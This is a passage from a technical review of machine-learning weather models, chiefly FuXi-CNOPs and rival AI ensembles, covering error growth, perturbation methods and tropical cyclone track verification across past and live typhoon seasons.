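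That second finding rests mainly on NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its differences began at less than a tenth of those in the European ensemble and did not catch up. The other three models started with about as much small-scale spread as the European ensemble. That spread was already at its maximum and stayed constant, so the experiment does not really test whether these models can produce rapid growth.

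### Coarse training data as the cause

Selz and Craig point to the training data to explain why such different networks share the same defect. Analyses such as ERA5 differ from the true state of the atmosphere by a full starting error, which is a thousand times the size of the perturbations in the main test. No network could learn the effect of such small changes from that data.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, agree that the data are responsible but attribute the problem to coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out small, fast processes or some of the variables. AI models trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, also lacked the butterfly effect. That output is coarse, but it has no data assimilation errors because it contains no observations.

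Hassanzadeh and colleagues' clearest experiment uses a version of the Lorenz-96 toy model. Eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, 32 for each slow variable, represent processes such as clouds. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design, six to forecast and six to run the system backwards. All 12 learned by minimising squared error, and they otherwise differed only in whether their training data included the fast variables and how far apart in time the samples were.

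The forecasting network trained on the coarsest data behaved like a real AI weather model. It forecast the slow numbers well, and small errors grew no faster than large ones. The network trained on complete data showed rapid error growth that closely resembled the butterfly effect, but its forecast errors were about seven times larger. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data learns how small processes affect large ones on average, without the fast error growth that comes with simulating them. If they are right, the lack of a butterfly effect is part of why AI models forecast so well.

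Results from networks run backwards in time support this account. A Pangu-style network trained on ERA5 produced useful reconstructions of past weather for up to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing destroy information, so a backward calculation with the full equations becomes unstable almost at once. A network can run backwards for days only because it has learned a system smoother than the real atmosphere.

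The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather. Huawei trained four separate versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, errors grew at the same slow rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew much faster and spread from small scales to large ones. But the time for which forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. (A forecast counted as useful while its departures from normal weather, about 5.5 km up, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones.)

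The drop in skill may also come from taking more steps, since every step adds some error. The 24-hour version needs about nine steps to reach 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version has taken 48 by the end of day two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also avoid calling the faster growth a true butterfly effect. The strongest early growth was not always in areas of rain, and the 1-hour version created more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. They left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees, where that version can become unstable. They ruled out rounding noise by checking that members with identical starting states stayed identical. The toy model is the cleaner experiment because they could add the fast numbers to it without changing the time step.

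The two teams disagree about what the missing growth implies about AI models. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this subject. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that an AI model is not necessarily wrong when it differs from a physics-based model, since physics-based models have shortcomings too. The dispute matters less for forecasts a few days ahead, because real starting errors are far from tiny.

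### What this means for FuXi-CNOPs

None of these experiments used FuXi-CNOPs, so applying their results to it is inference. The results are mostly favourable because the system's perturbations are large. Selz and Craig found that extra-fast growth sets in only when perturbations shrink below about 10% of today's starting errors. Pu and colleagues treated a wind change of 0.89 metres per second as close to a real starting error, which would put the threshold at about 0.09 metres per second. The wind changes in FuXi-CNOPs could reach 0.46 metres per second even if the search spread them evenly over the globe, and they should be much larger near the storm. At that size, AI models and physics-based models behave alike, and rounding noise is irrelevant.

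FuXi probably lacks the butterfly effect too. Like Pangu-Weather and most of the other models in these tests, it was trained on ERA5, and it forecasts in six-hour steps. In the 6-hour version of Pangu-Weather, tiny differences jumped in the first step and then grew slowly. Li and colleagues write that FuXi is extremely sensitive to its starting state, like the systems that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1963 and 1969. FuXi's sensitivity is real, but it probably resembles that of the 1963 system, in which small errors grow exponentially at a rate that does not depend on their size. In the 1969 system, smaller errors grow faster, which creates a fixed limit to forecasting.

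Li and colleagues suggest that training on squared error leaves the ensemble with too little spread on the later days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' experiments with toy networks also bear on this suggestion. Networks trained on squared error did show rapid growth when their data were complete, which is evidence against squared error as the main cause when rapid growth is absent.

A network trained on squared error has nothing to average when the data are complete, because only one outcome can follow from a given input. But coarse data allow many outcomes, and averaging them could still suppress the rapid growth of small errors. Generative models such as GenCast draw one possible outcome at a time instead of predicting an average, and they also lack the butterfly effect. This is stronger evidence than the toy networks, because it shows that a model can lack rapid growth without averaging.

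Even so, squared error might reduce FuXi's spread in another way. The shortage of spread Li and colleagues report is in perturbations of ordinary size after several days, not tiny ones in the first hours. Selz and Craig saw the DKE of some AI models fall slightly at the start because the models smoothed away fine detail. If FuXi does the same, part of each perturbation disappears before it can grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test this, so Li and colleagues' explanation remains possible but unproven. Perturbing the model while it runs, as Li and colleagues propose, could help whichever explanation is right, but retraining FuXi with a different measure of error might not.

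The concentration of the perturbations near the storm may matter just as much. Suppose that 95% of a perturbation's energy lies within 1% of the globe and that all of it is in the wind. The typical change over the remaining 99% is then about 0.1 metres per second. If it doubles every two days, it reaches 0.57 metres per second after five days. A real forecast might begin with an error of 0.89 metres per second, which would grow to about 5 at the same rate. The 31 members would therefore agree far too closely about distant weather systems, including those that reach the typhoon on the fourth or fifth day. The actual share of energy near the storm may be smaller than 95%, which would weaken this effect but not reverse it. The effect is also consistent with the finding of Pu and colleagues that the distant surroundings matter most for long-range tracks.

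Selz and Craig note that fast error growth from small scales may matter more than usual during heavy thunderstorms over land and when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude weather system. Many typhoons that curve towards Korea and Japan make this transition. An AI ensemble with too little error growth might be most overconfident about those storms, though nobody has yet tested this with FuXi.

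### Comparing perturbations with known errors

Other groups have developed tools that could test FuXi-CNOPs more directly. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes a way to find fast-growing perturbations in Pangu-Weather using only ordinary runs of the model, without computing gradients. The method starts with random noise, runs the model forward, identifies which combinations of the perturbations grew most, and repeats. After a few rounds, the perturbations grow from the beginning of the forecast, unlike random noise. Li and colleagues could use this method to make a singular-vector ensemble in FuXi and find out how much the nonlinear search adds.

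Gradients can also show which changes to the starting state would have made a past forecast more accurate. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) defines the error as the difference between the forecast and ERA5 in a chosen region, and computes how that error responds to a small change at each point of the starting state. A CNOP contains no information about what actually happened, because the search for it compares one forecast with another. If the CNOPs for past typhoon forecasts were usually strongest where the error responded most, that would be good evidence that FuXi-CNOPs perturbs the right areas.

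Such a response does not prove that the starting state was wrong there. For the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, researchers used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state and reduced the ten-day forecast error by 85%. The adjustment may have partly corrected errors in ERA5 and partly compensated for faults in GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* tries to separate these two effects using the same kind of adjustment.

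The test that would answer the question most directly needs no new forecasts. FuXi-CNOPs starts from a 12-hour forecast, and ERA5 contains a better estimate of the weather at the same moment. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of the real starting error, *e*, for each of the 91 cases. The share of it that the 15 perturbations can represent is

share = Σ ⟨*e*, *p*ₖ⟩² / (⟨*p*ₖ, *p*ₖ⟩ ⟨*e*, *e*⟩),

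with the same weighted sums of products that keep the perturbations at right angles. The share would be small in any case, because 15 patterns cannot describe the weather of the whole globe. It would be more telling to calculate it only for the area around the storm and to compare it with the share for 15 random patterns of similar smoothness. If the CNOPs did no better than the random patterns, they could still be useful for finding dangerous possibilities, but there would be little reason to treat the 31 tracks as equally likely.

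## Other AI ensembles tested on past storms

Li and colleagues compared FuXi-CNOPs only with a physics-based ensemble, although several AI ensembles already existed. One of them also runs FuXi and takes its perturbations from errors in FuXi's recent forecasts. The others use networks trained to produce many different forecasts from a single starting state.

### Perturbing FuXi with its own recent errors

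Pu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *A fast physics-based perturbation generator of machine learning weather model*, create their perturbations in three steps.

1. At 25 moments, spaced 12 hours apart over the 12 days before the forecast starts, they take the FuXi forecast made 36 hours earlier and subtract the actual weather in ERA5. This gives 25 maps of FuXi's errors.
2. They add the opposite of each map, so that the errors average to zero, and calculate how errors in different places and variables vary together.
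3. They draw random perturbations that vary in the same way, and add them to the starting state.

Each perturbation is in effect a random mixture of the 25 maps,

*δx* = (1/5) × (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₂₅*e*₂₅),

where *e*ₖ is the *k*-th error map and each weight *w*ₖ is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A new member therefore needs only 25 more random numbers and one more run of FuXi, whereas FuXi-CNOPs needs a new search for every extra pair. The drawback is that even thousands of members can differ from the control in only 25 independent ways. Some of the maps are also almost two weeks old, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations depend only weakly on the current weather.

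The main test compared 50-member FuXi and IFS ensembles on 113 forecasts of 36 storms that made landfall between 2021 and 2023. From the second day, FuXi's mean track error was about 20% lower in the western North Pacific and up to 40% lower in the North Atlantic. Its CRPS improved by similar amounts, and it had better Brier scores for strikes within 30, 60 and 120 km. In the first 12 hours, FuXi did 10 to 20% worse, possibly because its starting perturbations were larger than ECMWF's. The results may be slightly too favourable, because Pu and colleagues chose the 36-hour interval by checking which worked best on their storms.

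The same paper reports the track errors of FuXi without perturbations, which are missing from the main text on FuXi-CNOPs. At five days, these were 300 km in the Pacific and 200 km in the Atlantic, compared with 370 and 410 km for ECMWF's single forecast. Weighting these errors to match the 51 Pacific and 40 Atlantic forecasts in the FuXi-CNOPs test gives averages of 256 km for FuXi and 388 km for ECMWF. FuXi's average is 34% lower, a slightly larger reduction than the 32.33% in the announcement.

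The close match is partly luck. The storms were different, FuXi had the advantage of starting directly from ERA5, and a single ECMWF forecast is usually a little less accurate than the ensemble mean. But the calculation makes it likely that FuXi alone accounts for most of the headline improvement. Pu and colleagues also attribute their ensemble mean's lower error to the accuracy of the unperturbed forecast, since both improved by similar amounts.

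The choice of perturbations mattered much more for the spread. In a smaller test of 27 forecasts of five storms from 2018, Pu and colleagues also tried random noise that varied independently from point to point. With this noise, the spread differed from the error of the mean by more than 200 km. With the error maps, the difference was below 60 km, about as good as the IFS ensemble. This supports the idea that well-chosen perturbations such as O-CNOPs can improve an AI ensemble's estimate of uncertainty even if they barely change its mean track.

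### What 2,000 members added

Pu and colleagues ran 2,000 members only in case studies, mainly a forecast of Typhoon Chanthu from 9 September 2021. Physics-based ensembles usually have 10 to 50 members, so they can miss unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 61% chance of being absent from 50 random members (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61), while 2,000 members should include about 20 examples. In the Chanthu forecast, the typhoon reached Japan within five days in some of the 2,000 members but in no member of either 50-member ensemble.

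The larger ensemble hardly changed the mean track error, but improved the CRPS and Brier scores by about 10%. Some of this improvement is probably chance, because Pu and colleagues used a "fair" version of the CRPS, which removes the penalty for having few members, so on average a larger ensemble should not score better on it. They found similar results for Typhoon Haikui, but caution against generalising from individual cases.

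### Turning noise into weather

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, its developers add random noise to real weather maps, and the network learns to remove it using the two preceding maps. To make a forecast, the network starts with pure noise and refines it over 20 rounds into a plausible map of the weather 12 hours later. It then uses that map to produce the next one. All the ensemble members share the same initial weather state, but their tracks diverge because each gets different noise at every step.

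The repeated refinement takes a lot of computing for an AI model. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, count 39 passes through the network per 12-hour step, or 1,170 for a 15-day forecast. They took about 30 minutes to run one ensemble member on a high-end graphics processor.

GenCast's developers judged its tracks by how much money they would save someone deciding whether to prepare for a storm. According to *GenCast* (2023), its one-day forecasts were significantly more valuable than the IFS ensemble's for a wide range of costs. Its forecasts up to seven days ahead were more valuable where preparing costs little compared with the damage it prevents. For this comparison, the developers scored each system against storm tracks in its own type of data. They used ERA5 for GenCast and, for the IFS ensemble, ECMWF's operational analyses, which are estimates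 of the current weather made in time for forecasting. When they scored both systems against the operational analyses, GenCast's advantage shrank, especially on the first day.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares ATLAS, a newer AI ensemble, with GenCast on the 46 storms of 2020 that lasted at least a week. ATLAS's mean track error was similar to GenCast's up to 80 hours ahead and lower after that.

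### Training on the CRPS

Developers can also make a network produce varied forecasts by changing what they reward in training. They give it random numbers as an extra input, make two forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ with different random numbers, and compare both with the actual value *y*. The penalty is the fair CRPS for two members:

penalty = ½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|.

Suppose the wind somewhere will be either 6 or 14 metres per second, with equal chances. A network that always forecasts 10 has an average penalty of 4, while one that forecasts 6 half the time and 14 the other half has an average penalty of 2, so training favours a realistic range of outcomes. With squared error, which FuXi's developers used, the constant forecast has an average penalty of 16 and the varied forecasts have 32, so training favours forecasting 10 metres per second, a wind speed that never occurs.

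Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network) uses this kind of training. It draws 32 random numbers for each member and six-hour step, which slightly alter the calculations throughout the network. The penalty is calculated separately for each place and variable, so in principle the network could produce maps whose parts do not fit together. Alet, Price and colleagues suggest in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) that it avoids this because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe. They also train four separate networks and take a quarter of the members from each, to represent uncertainty about the model itself. FGN needs one pass per step and makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's processors, eight times faster than GenCast.

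Alet and colleagues tested FGN on the named storms of 2023, starting from operational analyses and using 56 members. Between three and five and a half days ahead, its mean track was about as accurate as GenCast's at one day less lead time. Part of this advantage came from the tracking program, which makes fewer mistakes with FGN's six-hourly weather maps than with GenCast's 12-hourly ones. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps had larger errors than the six-hour version, but was still more accurate than GenCast from the second day.

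FGN is also the basis of DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones. Its developers trained it on weather maps and the best tracks of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts each storm's position, strength and size directly, so it doesn't need a separate tracking program. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025 and found an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) gives the model's three-day track error as around 100 km.

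ECMWF's own AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, is also trained with a CRPS loss, but it adds independent random numbers at every point of the network's internal grid. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) compares 50 AIFS-ENS members with the 9 km IFS ensemble on general weather. AIFS-ENS was more accurate for most surface variables when checked against observations.

In 2022 and 2023, the version of AIFS that makes a single forecast had substantially smaller cyclone position errors than ECMWF's physics-based model. *AIFS* (2024) attributes this largely to the AI model's forecast storms lagging less behind the real ones. Storms in FuXi-CNOPs forecasts also lag less than those in the IFS ensemble. AIFS achieved this without O-CNOPs, which is another reason to credit FuXi-CNOPs' forecast model for the advantage rather than its perturbations.

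ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, which covers storms from 2022 to 2024, reports that additional training over several consecutive forecast steps produced much better tracks but storms that were far too weak. Additional training without the consecutive steps kept most of the track improvement and made the storms' strength much more realistic.

FuXi-ENS, from Fudan University, combines a learned perturbation module with a CRPS penalty. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* reports that it had lower track errors than the IFS ensemble in a test on all 90 tropical cyclones of 2018. In the five-storm test by Pu and colleagues, FuXi-ENS had a somewhat lower mean error and CRPS than the FuXi ensemble based on error maps. However, its spread and error differed by over 100 km, and its strike probabilities were less accurate.

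### Several ensembles under the same rules

Chalumeau and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they used the same tracking program and number of members for every system. They chose 178 storms from all oceans that reached hurricane strength, and started each forecast about 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed. To score a forecast, they turned the members' positions into a smooth probability map and read off the value at the storm's true position. An ensemble scores well on this measure if it is both accurate and suitably confident.

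| Storms | System | Storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble | Probability density at the storm's true position, relative to the IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 (NVIDIA) | 58% | 1.1 times |
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 1.2 times |
| 41 storms, 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% | 1.7 times |
| 41 storms, 2025 | FGN | about 90% | 2.5 times |

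The last column is calculated from the published average scores, which are logarithms. For FGN, the difference is 13.06 − 12.13 = 0.93, which gives a geometric average of *e*^0.93, or about 2.5. FGN also beat GenCast on 61% of the 2025 storms.

The scores exclude members in which the tracking program could not find the storm. In 2025, it found the storm in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the IFS ensemble's. Chalumeau and colleagues could not determine whether FGN's higher rate came from better forecasts or from storms that were easier for the program to detect. They also dropped 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few members contained them. The AI ensembles' peak winds were too low, and winds around the storms varied too little between their members, while the IFS ensemble's varied too much.

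### The case against trained ensembles

Trained AI ensembles can start from operational analyses instead of ERA5. Li and colleagues argue that these ensembles are impractical for real forecasting because they start from ERA5, which is not available in time. Many published tests did use ERA5, including those of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 on the 2021–2023 storms. However, Google DeepMind gave GenCast and FGN additional training on ECMWF's operational analyses, and the 2025 forecasts in the comparison above started from such analyses. Both models beat the IFS ensemble by more in that test than GenCast did with ERA5, but the storms and model versions also differed, so the change in starting data may not be the reason.

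By the time Li and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2025, other AI ensembles were already running every day. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in June that a real-time version of GenCast and an experimental cyclone model were producing live forecasts. ECMWF made AIFS-ENS operational the same year, according to a newsletter article cited by Chalumeau and colleagues. FuXi-CNOPs, by contrast, has only been tested with starting states from ERA5.

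The criticism of ERA5 applies better to the experiment by Pu and colleagues, because they added their perturbations directly to ERA5 data. Their method could use operational analyses instead, since it needs only a starting state and a record of recent forecasts. They cite research showing that AI models trained on ERA5 also work well with ECMWF's analyses.

A more substantial concern is that GenCast and FGN start every member from the same state, so they do not explicitly represent errors in it. Their training may partly compensate, because the analyses they are trained on also contain errors, so the networks have to account for some uncertainty about the starting weather when they predict the next map. The shortage of variation in the winds around the 2025 storms could mean that they account for too little, but it could also have other causes.

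Li and colleagues also object that describing the uncertainty completely would take an infinite number of members. That applies to any ensemble, including one with 31 members. In practice, a system only needs enough members to be useful, and FGN and GenCast, with 49 members each, beat the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext Cyclones can run 1,000 members to capture rare events, but it also runs a 50-member version. Adding members is also quick, because computers can run them all at once.

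Their claim that Pu and colleagues needed some 2,000 members for reliable forecasts is mistaken, because the 20% and 40% improvements and the good match between spread and error came from 50 members. By the earlier estimate, with 50 search rounds per perturbation, the 31 members of FuXi-CNOPs take about five times as much computing as 50 members made from error maps.

The objection about interpretability is stronger. A forecaster cannot trace a turn in one of FGN's tracks to a particular change in today's weather, as they could with a CNOP, because the 32 random numbers have no physical meaning and the network draws new ones at every step. Pu and colleagues raise the same objection to trained ensembles. Their error maps share the CNOP's advantage because they are also visible changes to the starting weather.

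Forecasters can still learn from the weather maps that a trained ensemble produces. For example, they could sort FGN's members by whether the storm turns or goes straight, then compare the subtropical high in the two groups after one or two days. This would identify the feature to watch, though not necessarily where an extra observation would help. The method works only if the maps are physically consistent, and some evidence suggests they are. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether members with stronger winds also had lower central pressure, as real storms do. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

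### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The 32.33% for FuXi-CNOPs is hard to compare with the 40% that Pu and colleagues found in the Atlantic, or with the one-day lead of DeepMind's cyclone model, because each figure depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

| System | Storms | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi-CNOPs | 62 storms in two oceans, 2018–2023 | IFS ensemble | mean track error up to 32.33% lower |
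| FuXi with error maps | 36 landfalling storms in two oceans, 2021–2023 | IFS ensemble | about 20% lower in the Pacific, up to 40% in the Atlantic |
| FuXi-ENS | all 90 storms of 2018 | IFS ensemble | smaller total track errors |
| FGN | named storms of 2023 | GenCast | lead of about one day |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | storms of 2023–2025 | leading operational models | lead of at least one day |

The choice of storms alone can double the result, and Pu and colleagues' result was twice as large in one ocean as in the other. DeepMind's rules for WeatherNext Cyclones exclude the period after a storm becomes a mid-latitude weather system. ECMWF's forecasts have placed some storms of this kind far behind their actual positions, so including them would probably make an AI model that moves storms faster look better.

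Systems tested on older storms were also compared with a weaker IFS ensemble, because ECMWF has since improved it. Chalumeau and colleagues list four versions in use between 2021 and 2023 and a fifth for the 2025 storms. Pu and colleagues describe all their European forecasts as version 48r1, the same mistake as in the FuXi-CNOPs paper.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop scoring the mean track as members lose the storm. Alet and colleagues stopped once fewer than half of FGN's members still had a storm, while the minimum for WeatherNext Cyclones was 30%. A higher minimum removes more of the uncertain forecasts, which tend to have large errors.

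The results are also reported in different units. ECMWF's errors of 190 km after three days and 320 km after five suggest an error of about 255 km after four. A system with a one-day lead over ECMWF would have that error after five days, a reduction of 20%. This doesn't show that the system is worse than FuXi-CNOPs, whose 32.33% is a peak from different storms. A share of storms won, such as FGN's 90%, can't be converted to a percentage reduction because it doesn't measure the size of each win.

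The ranking of AI and physics-based ensembles can reverse from one test to another. *TCBench* (2026) is a shared benchmark for storms from 2023 that includes GenCast, AIFS and a DeepMind cyclone model. Chalumeau and colleagues report that the American weather service's physics-based ensemble had a better CRPS for tracks on this benchmark than the AI ensembles.

### A test that would allow a ranking

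A fair ranking would need storms that no developer had used for training or tuning, such as those of 2025 and 2026, chosen by a rule published in advance. All the systems would start from the same operational analyses at the same times and provide a position every six hours. The organisers would use one tracking program to extract storm tracks from the weather maps, and would score the tracks that WeatherNext Cyclones predicts directly as a separate entry. They would compare the systems once with equal numbers of ensemble members and once with equal computing.

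The test should report the mean track error, the CRPS, the strike probabilities and the spread for the same forecasts, and treat lost storms the same way for every system. To separate the effect of O-CNOPs from that of FuXi, it should also include FuXi's control forecast and a FuXi ensemble with error maps.

Much of what such a test requires already exists. FuXi and DeepMind's cyclone model are open source, and Chalumeau and colleagues prepared their code for reuse. Computing is also unlikely to be an obstacle. On the earlier estimate, one FuXi-CNOPs forecast takes as much computing as 256 ordinary five-day forecasts, so making one for each of the 53 storms from 2025 would be equivalent to running 13,568 ordinary forecasts. If FuXi needs ten seconds for each of these, a single graphics processor could finish in about 38 hours. By comparison, Chalumeau and colleagues used more than 6,000 processor-hours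 to run GenCast and FourCastNet 3.

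## AI track forecasts in live typhoon seasons

A live typhoon season automatically meets several conditions of a fair test. Developers cannot tune a system on storms that have not formed yet, and a weather service has to forecast every storm, including those its models handle poorly. Each run must start from the weather estimate available at the time, and it helps forecasters only if it finishes before they publish their forecasts.

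The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which covers the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, issues its noon forecast at 15:00 UTC, but the noon run of the American global model finishes at about 16:00. Forecasters therefore take the track from the 06:00 run and shift it to pass through the storm's noon position. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores these shifted tracks, so a model's live error includes the error added by using older data, which tests on past storms usually leave out.

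### The status of FuXi-CNOPs

The published accounts of FuXi-CNOPs do not describe any live forecasts. Li and colleagues call the system a step towards operational AI forecasting and write that its operational potential needs further research. 胡's article of 1 August 2026 covers only the tests on past storms and the team's plans. Duan's abstract for a conference in Utrecht that September still describes operational use as something expected. A forecasting centre could be trying the system without announcing it.

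China's National Meteorological Center runs FuXi itself and several other AI models live, starting them from ECMWF's analyses, to guide its forecasters, according to the Typhoon Committee's *Activity Report 2025*. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* (Lai, 2025) reports that the Hong Kong Observatory has run AI models, including FuXi, in real time since mid-2023. The observatory has also tested FuXi-ENS, the related ensemble with learned perturbations, but the Typhoon Committee's report contains no scores for it.

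A centre could run FuXi-CNOPs live with the same design as the test on past storms, replacing only ERA5. It would start FuXi from an operational analysis 12 hours old and perturb the resulting forecast of the present weather. That forecast would be ready in advance, so the 15 searches could run before the latest observations arrived. But the ensemble would not use the last 12 hours of observations. Shifting the tracks, as the NHC does, would correct the storm's position but not the winds around it.

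### The 2024 typhoon season

The Typhoon Committee's report compares 19 sets of AI forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2024. They come from seven AI models, which five agencies ran with different starting data. Sixteen of the sets were made in real time, and the Japan Meteorological Agency produced the other three afterwards. The table shows the average track errors in kilometres for some of the 19 sets.

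| AI model and agency | Starting data | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi, Hong Kong | ECMWF | 54 | 73 | 121 | 182 | 293 |
| FuXi, Shanghai | ECMWF | 65 | 79 | 132 | 195 | 337 |
| Pangu-Weather, Korea | ECMWF | 54 | 83 | 135 | 208 | 318 |
| Pangu-Weather, Korea | Korean model | 77 | 111 | 194 | 320 | 569 |
| GraphCast, Korea | ECMWF | 52 | 82 | 134 | 187 | 340 |
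| GraphCast, Korea | Korean model | 74 | 105 | 161 | 265 | 500 |
| Average of all 19 sets | various | 64 | 97 | 159 | 246 | 417 |

Hong Kong's FuXi forecasts had the lowest five-day error of all 19 sets, 30% below the average. This is good evidence that the forecast model inside FuXi-CNOPs works well without ERA5. But the report's tables do not give the number of forecasts in each average, and one season is a small sample.

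The starting data made a large difference. When the Korean agency started Pangu-Weather and GraphCast from its own model's analysis instead of ECMWF's, their five-day errors rose by 79% and 47%, respectively. Both effects are larger than the 32.33% in the FuXi-CNOPs announcement, so that system's live accuracy would depend heavily on whose analysis it started from. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP models*, also suggest that Pangu-Weather's better tracks may come from better starting data.

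Shanghai's five-day error for FuXi was 15% higher than Hong Kong's, even though both used the same model and the same source of starting data. The agencies used different programs to find the storm's centre, and Hong Kong made four forecasts a day while Shanghai made two. A gap of this size between two systems may therefore have little to do with their forecast models.

The Typhoon Committee also compared AI models with five agencies' official forecasts and the physics-based models of ECMWF and Japan. The AI models had the smallest average track errors, and their lead grew with time. But the AI group included only the best-performing model from each of four contributors, chosen after the season, so their lead looks larger than a forecaster could have relied on beforehand. Lai reports a similar ranking from Hong Kong's checks and warns that the AI models' average error on the fifth day was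 still 300 to 400 km.

By the fifth day, all 19 sets of forecasts in 2024 moved the storms too fast on average, and most placed them too far right. Typhoon Shanshan caused much of both biases. In the test on past storms, both of FuXi-CNOPs' biases were close to zero, but the 2024 results suggest that a single difficult typhoon could change that.

The same report describes two Japanese experiments that help show what an ensemble can add. In the first, researchers ran Pangu-Weather for all typhoons from 2021 to 2023. It reduced the usual slow bias near Japan and handled unusual tracks well, but it did not correct the forecasts that many physics-based models had gotten badly wrong. In the second, they started GraphCast from the perturbed states of Japan's 51-member ensemble for the storms of 2023. The mean track tended to be less accurate than the control. The sample may have been too small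 to be conclusive, but the result suggests that perturbing an AI model's starting state does not automatically improve its mean track.

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The NHC first used AI models in real time in 2025. Its staff and partners tested them before relying on them and brought them into forecasting during the season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. That year's official forecasts were therefore based partly on AI guidance.

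The table gives average track errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, converted from nautical miles to kilometres. All three columns cover the same forecasts. The Google DeepMind figures are for its ensemble mean, and the ECMWF figures are for its single physics-based forecast.

| Ocean and lead time | Forecasts | Official NHC | Google DeepMind | ECMWF, physics-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 h | 170 | 58 | 49 | 70 |
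| Atlantic, 48 h | 135 | 91 | 77 | 121 |
| Atlantic, 72 h | 103 | 151 | 123 | 190 |
| Atlantic, 96 h | 78 | 211 | 207 | 234 |
| Atlantic, 120 h | 59 | 312 | 321 | 323 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 h | 157 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 h | 116 | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 h | 87 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 h | 66 | 144 | 105 | 185 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 h | 49 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

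At three days, DeepMind's error was 35% lower than ECMWF's in the Atlantic and 36% lower in the eastern Pacific. An AI system can thus beat a leading physics-based model by about a third under live conditions, although a little of the difference probably comes from averaging an ensemble. At five days, DeepMind's error was still 36% lower in the eastern Pacific but less than 1% lower in the Atlantic. The five-day averages come from 59 and 49 forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same storm, so either figure could be quite different in another year.

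The table also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

The NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, the year before it used these AI models in real time (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). In 2025 the forecasts were better than the five-year average but set no records. How hard storms are to forecast varies too much from year to year for a comparison of the two seasons to measure the effect of AI.

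ECMWF's own AI model, which also ran in 2025, forecast tracks more accurately than both the centre's physics-based model and the NHC's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Results for 2026 are only interim. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, according to figures from a former NHC branch chief in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

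Yang and colleagues evaluated track forecasts for the 27 named storms of 2025 in the western North Pacific. The forecasts came from five agencies, eight physics-based models, six AI models and five ensembles. One-day track errors were lower than in 2024, and some were close to record lows. Beyond two days, the gaps between the AI models' errors grew. Many forecasts placed Super Typhoon Halong too far west, and that one storm substantially affected the average errors at long lead times.

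Hong Kong began using AI models in operational typhoon forecasting in 2025. Choy and colleagues found that the AI models had smaller track errors than the physics-based models in the comparison and settled on the right track earlier. Their forecasts also changed less from one run to the next, which matters to officials because they may have to reverse a decision if the forecast track jumps. Choy and colleagues caution that their study covered one season, a selection of AI models and only the storms in the Hong Kong Observatory's area.

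### Typhoon Dolphin

Forecasters had both kinds of model available when Typhoon Dolphin approached China in August 2026. The main uncertainty was the subtropical high. US military forecasters, in a forecast published by the disaster-information centre PDC, expected a trough of low pressure over Siberia to weaken the high and slow the storm. The high would then rebuild to the northeast, and Dolphin would speed up, curve northwest and reach China just after 72 hours.

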